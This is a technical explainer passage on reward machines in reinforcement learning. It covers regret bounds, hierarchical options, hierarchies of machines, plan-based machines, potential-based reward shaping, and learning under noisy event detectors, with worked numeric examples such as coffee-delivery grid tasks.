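- D m n √(kT) for a standard algorithm that treats the product process as an ordinary decision process;
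- D n √(kT), at worst, for the algorithm that uses the machine.

With 50 machine states, the second bound is 50 times smaller. For very long runs the advantage falls to √m, or about 7.

The number of machine states can still affect the second bound through D, because a long task takes many steps to complete. Bourel and colleagues reduce this effect by measuring distances only between machine states that the agent could reach in its next step. In one example, the machine's states form a ring, and each event moves the machine one place in either direction. With 100 machine states and a probability of 0.1 for the environment's slow transitions, D is about 501, but the restricted distances are at most about 21. In cases like this, the advantage over the standard algorithm can grow to m² for runs of moderate length.

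They also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least about √(D n k T) in the worst case. This lower bound, too, depends on m only through D. The better of their two upper bounds is larger by a factor of about √(DK), where K is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

Bourel and colleagues tested their algorithm on patrolling the corners of a two-room and a four-room grid, and the two ends of a six-state chain. They gave the competing algorithms both the product state and the reward function, but their own algorithm had much lower regret in all three environments, averaged over 100 or 200 runs. This is better evidence for the value of the machine's structure than a comparison with a learner that isn't given the machine state.

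Later work covers machines whose transitions are random, such as a card reader that sometimes needs several swipes. An agent then cannot simply look up where another machine state would have led. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues let the agent learn the machine's transition probabilities as well as the environment's. If at most e labels matter in any machine state, their bound is

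D √((m²e + n²k) T),

compared with D m n √(kT) for the standard algorithm. The costs of learning the machine and the environment are added under the root instead of multiplied. With 100 environment states, 4 actions, 10 machine states and 4 relevant labels, the new bound is about ten times smaller.

If the agent already knows the machine's probabilities and every episode lasts H steps, a stronger result is available. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a bound of

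√(HnkT) + H²n²k^(3/2) + H√T,

again without constants and logarithms. For long enough runs the first term dominates, and the bound then matches the best that any algorithm can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. But "long enough" means that T is at least H³n³k². With episodes of 100 steps, 100 environment states and 4 actions, that is 16 trillion steps.

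## How does the machine divide a task into subtasks?

CRM gets more information from each step, but it still treats the task as one long problem. An agent can also use the machine to split the task up, because every transition marks a subgoal. In the coffee-and-mail task, for example, it can learn separate policies for getting the coffee, getting the mail and going to the office, and another policy that chooses among them. HRM, the hierarchical method that Toro Icarte and colleagues compared with CRM, works this way.

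### One option for each transition

HRM is built from options, which are sub-policies with conditions for starting and stopping. It has one option for each pair of machine states (u, v) where some label takes the machine from u to v, including pairs where v = u. The agent can start the option (u, v) whenever the machine is in u. The option stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. Because the machine stays in u while the option runs, the option's policy needs only the environment state s as input.

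The coffee-and-mail machine has nine options, five for transitions between states and four for self-loops, which leave the state unchanged:

| Option | Subtask |
|---|---|
| u₀ → u₁ | get coffee before the mail |
| u₀ → u₂ | get mail before the coffee |
| u₁ → u₃ | get mail when the agent already has coffee |
| u₂ → u₃ | get coffee when the agent already has mail |
| u₃ → t | go to the office |
| u₀ → u₀, u₁ → u₁, u₂ → u₂, u₃ → u₃ | stay in the current machine state |

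Suppose the agent starts the option for getting coffee first, but steps on the mail before reaching the coffee. The machine moves to u₂ and the option stops without reaching its goal. The agent then chooses between the two options that start in u₂.

A self-loop option is useful if the machine gives a reward for remaining in a state. Toro Icarte and colleagues left these options out because no optimal policy in their experiments needed one. They also left out options that led to failure, such as breaking a decoration. That leaves five options for the coffee and mail task.

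### Training the options and the higher policy

While the agent trains the option (u, v), the reward for each step is the machine's own reward in u, plus

- a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to v;
- a penalty r⁻ if the step moves it from u to some other state;
- nothing if the machine stays in u.

Self-loop options have no bonus or penalty. In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0, so an agent that reached the wrong state missed the bonus but received no penalty.

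Every real step trains all the options at once, through the same counterfactual reasoning as in CRM. If r̂ is the option's reward for the step, the Q-learning target is

r̂ + γ maxₐ′ q_uv(s′, a′),

or r̂ alone if the step takes the machine out of u.

The higher policy chooses the next option from s and u, and it learns from the machine's rewards without the bonus or penalty. If an option runs for k steps, earns r₀, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁ and ends in (s′, u′), the target for choosing it is

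r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ maxᵥ′ q(s′, u′, v′).

The last term is the value of everything that follows the next subtask, so the higher policy's choice depends on later subtasks too. Suppose the coffee is 3 steps away in one direction and the mail is 4 steps away in the other. The office is 2 steps from the coffee and 7 from the mail. Getting the coffee first takes 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 steps, while getting the mail first takes 4 + 7 + 2 = 13. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 and 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so the higher policy learns to get the mail first, although the coffee is nearer.

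### The nearest coffee station

The options do not look ahead in this way, so HRM can settle on a suboptimal policy. Suppose the agent has to deliver coffee to an office 9 steps to the east. One coffee station is on the way, 5 steps east, and another is 3 steps west.

| Station | Steps to the coffee | Steps from there to the office | Total | Value for the option | Return for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
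| West | 3 | 12 | 15 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 |
| East | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The option for getting coffee earns a bonus of 1 at either station, but discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more, so the option learns to go west. The higher policy can't correct this because only one option leads from u₀ to u₁. More training doesn't help either, since the option is already optimal for its own reward.

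CRM avoids the problem because its target includes the value of what follows the transition. When the agent picks up coffee, the target is γ times the best Q-value in u₁ at that location, which is 0.9 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.28 at the western station and 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66 at the eastern one. As these values spread back to the starting cell, going east becomes the better choice.

A designer could fix this example by giving the two stations different events and separate machine states. HRM would then have an option for each station, and the higher policy could choose between them. But the procedure for shrinking a machine would merge the two new states again because they give the same rewards after every continuation, so the smallest machine for a reward is not always the best one for HRM.

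The loss can look small or large depending on the measure. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task that an optimal policy finishes in 100 steps and HRM finishes in 104. HRM's average reward per step is then 96% of the optimum, but its discounted return is only 66% of the optimum with γ = 0.9, and 41% with γ = 0.8. They used discounted returns in their 2018 experiments and later switched to average reward per step for this reason.

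Another repair is to change the options' reward, as Levina and colleagues do when they adjust it to the length of the whole episode. They compare the episode with the best one so far and compute two numbers:

- how many steps shorter the subtask was than in the best episode;
- how many steps longer the whole episode was than the best one.

Let d be the larger number. If the other rewards are all zero, the agent receives 1 for the subtask when d = 0, and γᵈ⁺¹ otherwise. In the corridor, the best episode takes 9 steps, 5 of them to get the coffee. Going via the western station shortens the subtask by 2 steps but lengthens the episode by 6, so d = 6 and the reward is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Going west is now worth 0.81 × 0.48 ≈ 0.39 to the option, less than the 0.66 for going east.

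Levina and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning keeps its optimality guarantee with this reward. The agent must still find the shorter trip by exploring. Until it does, the 15-step trip is the best it has found and earns the full reward.

### A task that suits HRM

On some tasks, looking only as far as the next subgoal barely hurts performance. For example, in Toro Icarte and colleagues' chain task, a simulated cheetah has to run past points B, C, D and E to reach F as soon as possible. The reward machine has six states in a chain and moves to the next state at each point. The cheetah receives a reward of 1000 at F and only the control penalty before that.

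In 20 runs, HRM learned to reach F in fewer than 90 steps on average. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because it had no reward to share until the robot reached F. HRM gave the robot a bonus for reaching each point along the way. Running to B as fast as possible also left the robot well placed to run on to C, whereas in the lap task it had to brake and turn round. Decomposition therefore works best when the best policies for the subtasks combine into a nearly optimal policy for the whole task.

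### Machines that call other machines

HRM has two levels, options and a policy that chooses among them. A long task may have subtasks with subtasks of their own, and the same subtask may occur in several places. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. The paper also abbreviates these hierarchies as HRM, but they are a kind of machine, not the learning method described above.

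A hierarchy is a set of reward machines, one of which is the root. Each transition specifies a machine to call and a context, which is a condition the label must satisfy when the call begins. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, the calling machine completes its transition. An ordinary transition is a call to a trivial machine that returns immediately. If any machine reaches a rejecting state, the whole task fails.

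For example, in a Minecraft-like grid the agent can make a book by making paper and leather, in either order, and then visiting one more location. Making paper and making leather each take two events in sequence. The root machine calls the paper and leather machines, so it does not have to list their steps.

The hierarchy stores unfinished calls on a stack. No machine may call itself, directly or through others, so the stack cannot grow beyond a fixed height, and the hierarchy cannot express everything a pushdown reward machine can. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, a single machine without calls. They build it by replacing each call with a separate copy of the called machine's inner states.

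These copies can make the flat machine exponentially larger than the hierarchy. In one example, the lowest machine has three states and reads a and then b. Each machine above it also has three states and calls the machine below twice in a row. Each level added doubles the number of events in the task, so a hierarchy of height h describes a sequence of 2ʰ events with 3h states. The flat machine is a chain of 2ʰ + 1 states, none of which can be merged.

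| Height | States in the hierarchy | States in the flat machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,048,577 |

The hierarchy saves states only by reusing machines. If each machine called the one below it only once, the hierarchy would have 2h states and the flat machine would have two.

To learn policies, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the agent one option for each call and one for each condition that it can satisfy directly. The policy for a called machine depends on the environment state, that machine's state and the context, but not on the rest of the stack. The agent therefore learns how to make paper only once and uses the same policy wherever a task requires paper. Reusing the policy brings back the problem of the nearest coffee station, because the best way to make paper may depend on what comes next. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call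 the resulting policies recursively optimal, since each is optimal only for its own subtask.

They compared hierarchies with equivalent flat machines in a grid of four rooms, each with a lava cell that ended the episode in failure. On the simplest of three tasks, the methods learned at a similar rate. On the two longer tasks, the agent with the hierarchy learned faster than agents that used the flat machine with either options or CRM. The hierarchy helped less in a small open grid, where rewards were easy to find, and in grids without lava, where the agent could reach the goal whatever options it chose.

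Policies from easier tasks also helped the agent explore harder ones. On a task that built on making a bucket, an agent that used only single moves needed about 128 times as many episodes to find successful runs as one that used the options it had already learned. Reusing machines also helped a program that infers them from such runs. It took 1.5 seconds for this task when it could call the existing bucket machine, while four methods that had to find a flat machine took 3.2 to 347.5 seconds.

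However, a hierarchy can restrict the agent. While the paper machine is running, events that matter only for leather have no effect, so an agent that has started on paper must finish it before making progress on leather, even if the material for leather is in the next cell. A machine that lets the agent interleave the two sequences needs 3 × 3 = 9 states before the final event.

### Keeping every plan open

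Even a perfect higher policy can choose only among the transitions in the machine. If the designer writes "iron, then wood", the agent cannot earn the reward by collecting wood first. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) avoids such restrictions by building the machine from every plan that reaches the goal.

The method starts with a planning domain, a simplified description of the environment that consists of facts and high-level actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects. In the paper's example, the agent can build a bridge either by collecting wood and iron and using a factory, or by collecting wood and grass and using a toolshed.

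A sequential plan lists actions in a fixed order, while a partial-order plan fixes the order only where it matters. For example, the partial-order plan for an iron bridge requires collecting both materials, in either order, before using the factory. The bridge task has two partial-order plans, one for iron and one for rope, which together allow four sequential plans.

A program finds all the partial-order plans and lists every order that they allow. Each unfinished sequence of planning states becomes a state of the reward machine, and all the plans share one goal state. For the bridge, the unfinished sequences are:

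- nothing collected;
- wood, iron or grass alone;
- wood then iron, or iron then wood;
- wood then grass, or grass then wood.

Including the goal state, the machine has nine states. The agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so with γ = 1 the best policy reaches it in the fewest steps.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this machine is at least as good as one for a machine built from any single partial-order plan, because this machine accepts every route that the smaller one accepts. For the same reason, an optimal policy for the partial-order machine is at least as good as one for any sequential plan it allows. The full machine also gives the best policy possible in the environment if the planning domain is adequate for the goal, meaning that the quickest route passes through all the events of some plan in a permitted order. If the designer forgot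 to include grass in the domain, no plan would contain the rope bridge, and the agent could miss a shorter route.

They tested the machines with Q-learning on the product state, without options. The three tasks were building a bridge, getting gold, and getting either gold or a gem. They ran each task on ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, chosen so that the best plan depended on where the agent started. After 10 million steps, agents with the maximally permissive machines earned more reward than the typical agent trained on a single plan, but they learned more slowly, especially on the gold-or-gem task.

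On one gold-or-gem map, the agents had these results from the same starting point:

| Machine built from | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All plans | 60 |
| The plan to get a gem | 60 |
| The plan to get gold over a rope bridge | 63 |
| The plan to get gold over an iron bridge | did not finish |

The agent with all the plans did no better here than the one with the right plan. But its designer didn't have to know in advance which plan was right, and the agent could choose a different one from another starting point. If the designer knows that one plan is always best, the agent should learn faster with a machine for that plan alone.

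The number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of planning actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using only a varied sample of plans when there are too many. They also propose learning an option for each planning action, which would let a higher-level policy choose among all the plans. However, each option could still go to the nearest wood when another source would make the whole trip shorter.

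### Reusing options

HRM assigns options to pairs of machine states, so it can learn the same skill several times. In the coffee-and-mail machine, u₀ → u₁ and u₂ → u₃ both require the agent to get coffee, and HRM learns a separate policy for each. Levina and colleagues instead learn one policy for each subtask. If an agent has to visit A, then B, then A again, their method learns two policies, whereas an ordinary machine needs one for each of its three states.

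The difference grows quickly when subtasks can come in any order. In the box-carrying task, HRM needs 7 options for two boxes and 1,279 for eight, even after merging duplicate states and leaving out self-loops. Sharing reduces these numbers to 3 and 9. HRM learned faster than every other method with two boxes, but with eight it did not settle on a solution within a million steps. The number of options is probably not the only cause. Boxes disappeared once collected, which made some counterfactual experiences wrong and left HRM with less to learn from.

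Options can also carry over to new tasks, as they did when Ardon and colleagues added checkpoints and when Varricchione and colleagues gave their pushdown agents more deliveries.

In these cases, somebody has to decide which subtasks count as the same. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses written descriptions of the subtasks to find similarities between them. A language model turns each machine state's description into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar descriptions tend to have similar embeddings. A single policy receives the embedding, so it can apply what it has learned in one machine state to related states, including those of machines it has never trained on. But if two states have identical descriptions, a policy that receives only the embedding and the environment state must act the same way in both. If both descriptions are "get coffee", for example, the policy can't learn to use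 one coffee station when the office comes next and another when the mail does.

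## Can the machine supply intermediate rewards without changing the task?

The reward machine for the coffee task gives a reward only when the agent delivers the coffee, so early in training almost every reward is zero. A designer can speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, such as a bonus for picking up the coffee. But the agent will maximise the new rewards, and it may find a better way to earn them than doing the task.

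### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

Suppose the coffee goes cold if the agent carries it through the marked location A, and the agent then needs a fresh cup. The machine has three states:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, needs coffee | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁, has hot coffee | A | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has hot coffee | office | t | 1 |

The agent starts one step from the coffee station. A is next to the station, and the office is four steps from it. The designer adds a bonus b every time the machine enters u₁. With γ = 0.9, an agent that fetches coffee and delivers it earns b + 0.9⁴ ≈ b + 0.66. An agent that walks back and forth between the station and A collects the bonus on every second step and earns

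b (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26b.

| Bonus | Return for finishing | Return for looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.63 |

Looping is better once the bonus b exceeds about 0.15. If the office were 20 steps from the station, a bonus of 0.03 would be enough to make looping better. The size of a safe bonus therefore depends on the floor plan, which the machine's designer may not know.

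A bonus can change the best policy even if the agent can collect it only once. In the earlier corridor, the western coffee station is nearer, but going east makes the whole trip shorter. With a bonus of 2 for getting coffee, going west earns 2 × 0.81 + 0.23 = 1.85 and going east earns 2 × 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.75.

### Potential-based shaping

Looping pays because the agent gains the bonus when it enters u₁ and loses nothing when it leaves. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, makes the agent pay for going back. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ. For a reward machine, the potential can depend on the machine state alone, and each step from u to u′ then earns an extra

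γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

In the hot-coffee task, let u₁ have a potential of 0.5 and the other states 0. Fetching coffee now adds 0.45, letting it go cold costs 0.5, each step spent carrying it costs 0.05, and delivering it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A round trip to A is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so looping earns nothing. An agent that delivers the coffee earns

0.45 − 0.05 (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.66,

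exactly as it did without the extra rewards.

The same cancellation happens on every run. If the machine passes through states w₀, w₁, …, w_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(w₁) − Φ(w₀)] + γ[γΦ(w₂) − Φ(w₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(w_T) − Φ(w₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term, γᵀΦ(w_T), is zero if the run ends in a terminal state with potential 0, and shrinks to zero if the run never ends and γ is below 1. The return therefore changes by −Φ(w₀), which the agent cannot influence. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so the optimal policies stay the same.

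The agent still has to see the machine state, u. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that the potential is a fixed function once the state includes u. For an agent that saw only its cell, the extra rewards would depend on history.

### Computing the potentials

The designer doesn't have to choose the potentials by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute them from the machine alone, using an approach they had introduced with Camacho in 2019. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label at every step. Value iteration starts with v(u) = 0 for every state and repeats the update

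v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until the values stop changing. This takes no experience in the environment. It requires a simple reward machine, because a general machine's rewards also depend on the environment step.

With γ = 0.9, the best label in u₁ is {office}, which earns 1 and ends the task, so v(u₁) = 1. The best label in u₀ is {coffee}, so v(u₀) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as potentials: −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for t. The original coffee task then has these rewards:

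| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Waiting with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

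"Waiting" here means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged, including a useful step towards the office.

The new rewards add 0.9 to the return of every run from the start, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. An agent that fetches coffee on step 3 and delivers it on step 7 earned 0.53 before and earns 1.43 now. Without coffee, an agent that breaks a decoration at once now earns 0.9, but so does one that waits forever, since 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. With coffee, both are worth 1. Under the original rewards, both earned 0.

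This guarantee concerns which policies are best, and an agent can still behave badly while learning. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first time the agent breaks a decoration without coffee, its estimate for that move rises to 0.45, while its first harmless step gets an estimate of only 0.045. The agent will rate breaking decorations higher until the small rewards for waiting have accumulated in the table.

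If safety violations during training matter, the designer needs a separate safeguard. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a second policy to minimise the probability of breaking a safety rule. This policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that is too risky.

### Using the values with a positive sign

Parac, Ardon and colleagues use the values themselves as potentials, not their negatives. They use a smaller discount factor for the machine than for the environment, because one machine transition usually takes many environment steps. Their update also discounts the reward on the transition itself, so with a machine discount of 0.5, u₁ has value 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and u₀ has value 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

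If the environment's discount factor is still 0.9, fetching coffee now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2. Without coffee, waiting earns −0.025 and breaking a decoration earns −0.25. With coffee, they earn −0.05 and −0.5. Every run from the start loses 0.25, so the ranking is again unchanged, but the immediate rewards now favour progress. Fetching coffee earns a positive reward because of the smaller discount factor; with 0.9 for both, it would earn 0.

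### Why terminal states need the same potential

A designer could stop rewarding the agent for breaking decorations by giving failure a lower potential than success, but the term γᵀΦ(w_T) would then depend on how the episode ends, which could change the best policy.

Suppose an agent with coffee is next to the office, and its only way in is a slippery step that reaches the office with probability 0.4 and hits a decoration with probability 0.6. Under the original rewards, trying is worth 0.4 and waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent should try. If success has a potential of 0 and failure has a potential of −1, trying loses 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 relative to waiting. That makes trying 0.14 worse than waiting, so the agent should wait forever.

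Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give all terminal states the potential 0. A shared nonzero potential could still change a task in which some runs never end, because only the runs that end would include the extra γᵀΦ(w_T).

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* departs from this rule. It defines a state's potential as the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path to the accepting state. In a coffee machine with four states, the accepting state has a potential of 4. The rejecting state has no path to the accepting state and gets a very large negative potential, which could make an agent refuse a worthwhile risk, as in the slippery example. The danger is smaller in the paper's office experiments because the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so it can avoid decorations altogether.

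Counting transitions can also fail to reward progress. In the paper's example machine, one label containing both coffee and office leads straight from u₀ to the accepting state. Both u₀ and u₁ are therefore one transition from the accepting state and have a potential of 3, so fetching coffee earns no more reward than waiting.

The agent in that paper has unreliable event detectors, so it tracks a probability for each machine state and uses the average potential, weighted by those probabilities. If it moves from certainty about u₀ to equal chances of u₁ and the accepting state, the extra reward with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. In tests on the coffee task, shaping sped up learning at every noise level, but final performance was only slightly higher with shaping than without it.

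### Where shaping helped

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested shaping with Q-learning, CRM and HRM. In the office and the Minecraft-like grid, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse. It did not help in continuous environments, and it made every method worse when agents learned ten tasks together in water world.

Part of the benefit in the grids may come from the starting values. In tabular Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to changing the initial table. Suppose that a learner without shaping has the estimates q(s, u, a), and that a learner with shaping has q(s, u, a) − Φ(u). After the same experience, the shaped learner's target is

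r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) + γ maxₐ′ [ q(s′, u′, a′) − Φ(u′) ] = r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − Φ(u).

This is the unshaped learner's target minus Φ(u), so the two tables still differ by Φ(u) after the update. Both learners rank the actions in each state the same way and therefore behave identically.

In the grid experiments, all Q-values started at 2, although no policy for the coffee task can earn more than 1. Shaping has the same effect on this task as lowering the starting values to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 in u₀ and 2 − 1 = 1 in u₁, which the designer could have done directly. High starting values make an agent try every action until its estimates fall, and lower ones shorten this phase.

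If the table starts at 0, the same potentials are equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1, below every true value. Almost anything the agent tries then looks better than what it hasn't tried, which discourages exploration. Neural networks often start with outputs near zero, so the same effect may have contributed to the poor results in water world, although the equivalence is exact only for tables.

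Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why shaping hurt HRM. The options offer one possible explanation. An option can end in machine states with different potentials, so the guarantee no longer applies to it. Suppose HRM trains the coffee option on the shaped rewards plus its usual bonus of 1. An agent that reaches the coffee on step n earns

0.9 (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹,

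while one that waits forever earns 0.9. Without shaping, the returns would be 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ and 0. Shaping thus makes the advantage of fetching coffee ten times smaller, and with a bonus below 0.9 the option would prefer to wait. This fits their observation that HRM with shaping did slightly better than plain HRM for some combinations of bonus and starting values.

### Rewarding progress between transitions

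Potentials that depend only on the machine state give every harmless step in u₀ the same reward, so they don't guide the agent towards the next transition. Parac, Ardon and colleagues therefore also tried a potential that rises as the agent approaches that transition. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, estimates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to satisfying the transition's condition. As this estimate rises, the potential moves from the value of the current machine state towards the value of completing the transition.

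In experiments on GeoGrid, a grid with three triangles and three circles in different colours, potentials from the machine alone led to faster learning than the machine's own rewards. Adding the progress estimates could speed up early learning further, but errors in the estimates hurt final performance on a task that required visiting the red, green and blue triangles in order. The estimates did not bring the same benefit on two more complicated tasks.

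Parac, Ardon and colleagues trace the problem on those two tasks to how their method combines conditions. For "and", they take the smaller of the two estimates, which can overstate progress. An agent standing between a green triangle and a red circle is close to something green and to a circle, but the green circle may be on the other side of the grid. Wrong estimates do not change the optimal policies as long as the potential is a fixed function of what the agent observes and is 0 at the end of an episode, but they can still mislead an agent that has limited time to learn.

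Across 12 tasks in three environments, the progress estimates made little difference to final success. For example, a simulated robot's success rate fell from 73% to 65% on the task of putting a cube in a drawer and opening a window, and rose from 53% to 58% on the task of closing and locking a drawer and a window. The rise is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the fall is twice the standard deviation of the runs without the estimates.

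### Paying for subgoals directly

Many reward machines give rewards for subgoals without using potentials. In an example by Krug and Neider, the agent receives 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks in order. The reward-machine baseline in *RLAF* (2025), a paper on learning from automaton feedback, also attaches rewards directly to the automaton's transitions. If these rewards describe what the designer wants, they are part of the task and don't distort it. But if the designer cares only about the last subtask, the earlier rewards can change the best policy, as the bonus did in the corridor.

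Repeated rewards are harmless when the repeated behaviour is the goal. The machine in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* gives a reward on every step while the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. The reward is the car's speed divided by its desired speed, so the car can keep collecting it only by driving quickly and safely. The method has no separate task reward, so it has no other optimal policies to preserve.

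*RewardFlow* (2026), a method for training AI agents, also derives rewards from potentials, which it estimates from a graph of the states in the agent's recent runs. It needs no reward machine or event labels. Its reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, so the cancellation above is exact only when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that kept moving between potentials of 0 and 1 would earn 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … ≈ 0.53 from this term, instead of the 0 it would earn if the discount factor were included.

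Other methods replace the original reward instead of adding to it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes one that learns a complete new reward over the product state. The paper classifies this method separately from shaping. The cancellation argument does not cover such a method, so its designer needs another reason to believe that the new reward favours the same policies.

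## Where do the machine and its event labels come from, and what if they are wrong?

The guarantees for the product state, CRM and shaping all assume that the machine describes the intended task and that every label is correct. A person or a program has to supply both the machine and the labels, and can get either wrong.

### A detector with false alarms

Suppose the agent in the coffee task relies on a detector that reports coffee on 5% of the steps where there is none, while the environment rewards only real deliveries. The agent's copy of the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ at the first false alarm. After n steps without real coffee, the copy is still correct with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at n = 14.

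| False alarms per step | Copy is probably wrong after | Chance it is wrong after 20 steps | Chance it is wrong after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 steps | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 2% | 10% |

Because no transition leads from u₁ back to u₀, one false alarm is enough to send the agent to the office without coffee, where it receives no reward.

Missed events do less damage in this task. If the detector misses real coffee, the copy stays in u₀, so the agent keeps looking for coffee and can step on the station again. If the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing the coffee on each visit, it misses two visits in a row only once in 400 attempts on average.

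Even an accurate detector can be unreliable when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a report of coffee is true is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

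With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the probability is only 0.26, so about three in four reports are false.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

Instead of trusting each report, the agent can keep a belief, a probability for each machine state. If b(u) is the current belief in state u and P(σ) is the probability that the true label is σ, the new belief in state v is

b′(v) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over all u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = v.

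If the agent is sure it is in u₀ and the 99% sensor reports coffee, its belief becomes about 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁. A policy that receives these numbers can learn when to go on to the office and when to look for coffee again.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses such beliefs in Prob-IRM, a method that also learns the machine. The first version stored Q-values in a table, so it had to round the beliefs to a limited set of values. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) presents a version that gives the exact beliefs to a neural network. Both versions assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person checks.

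A simpler approach is to accept any event whose probability exceeds a threshold and ignore the rest. In a test where each report was 80% likely to be true, a threshold of 0.7 worked well. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent rejected every report and could not learn a machine.

Beliefs can also be wrong, because the update treats each report as new evidence. If the agent stands still and the sensor repeats its report of coffee, the belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. Li, Chen and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2024. They trained a recurrent network to estimate the machine state, but the training required perfect labels. Prob-IRM does not solve the problem, though the problem had little effect in the experiments.

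### How much noise can the agent tolerate?

The main tests of Prob-IRM compared it with ISA, a similar method for learning machines that trusts every report, and with a recurrent network that had no machine. In most tasks, only the sensor for the first event the agent needed was noisy. At the highest noise level, the results were:

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then the office | solved | much worse than without noise | unreliable |
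| Coffee and mail, then the office | solved | much worse than without noise | failed |
| A, B, C and D in order | solved, except in one difficult set of maps | failed | failed |
| Red, green and blue balls in order | solved | much worse than without noise | learned much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | solved | worse than without noise | solved, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | solved | failed, even without noise | failed |

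The noise was milder than it sounds. At this level, the sensors' "confidence" of 80% means that 80% of their reports are true. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, a sensor that is equally accurate with and without coffee reaches this level only if it raises false alarms on about 0.5% of steps. The 5% detector above raises them about ten times as often.

With every agent's sensors at 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. It learns the machine from possible versions of each run, which it creates by drawing each event at random according to its probability. If each required event has a probability of 0.8, a version contains all of them with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 for three events and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for five.

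Even with the right machine, an agent can learn a suboptimal policy if its event labels are poor. In another test, the detectors were simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents with a correct handmade machine still settled on suboptimal policies, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse.

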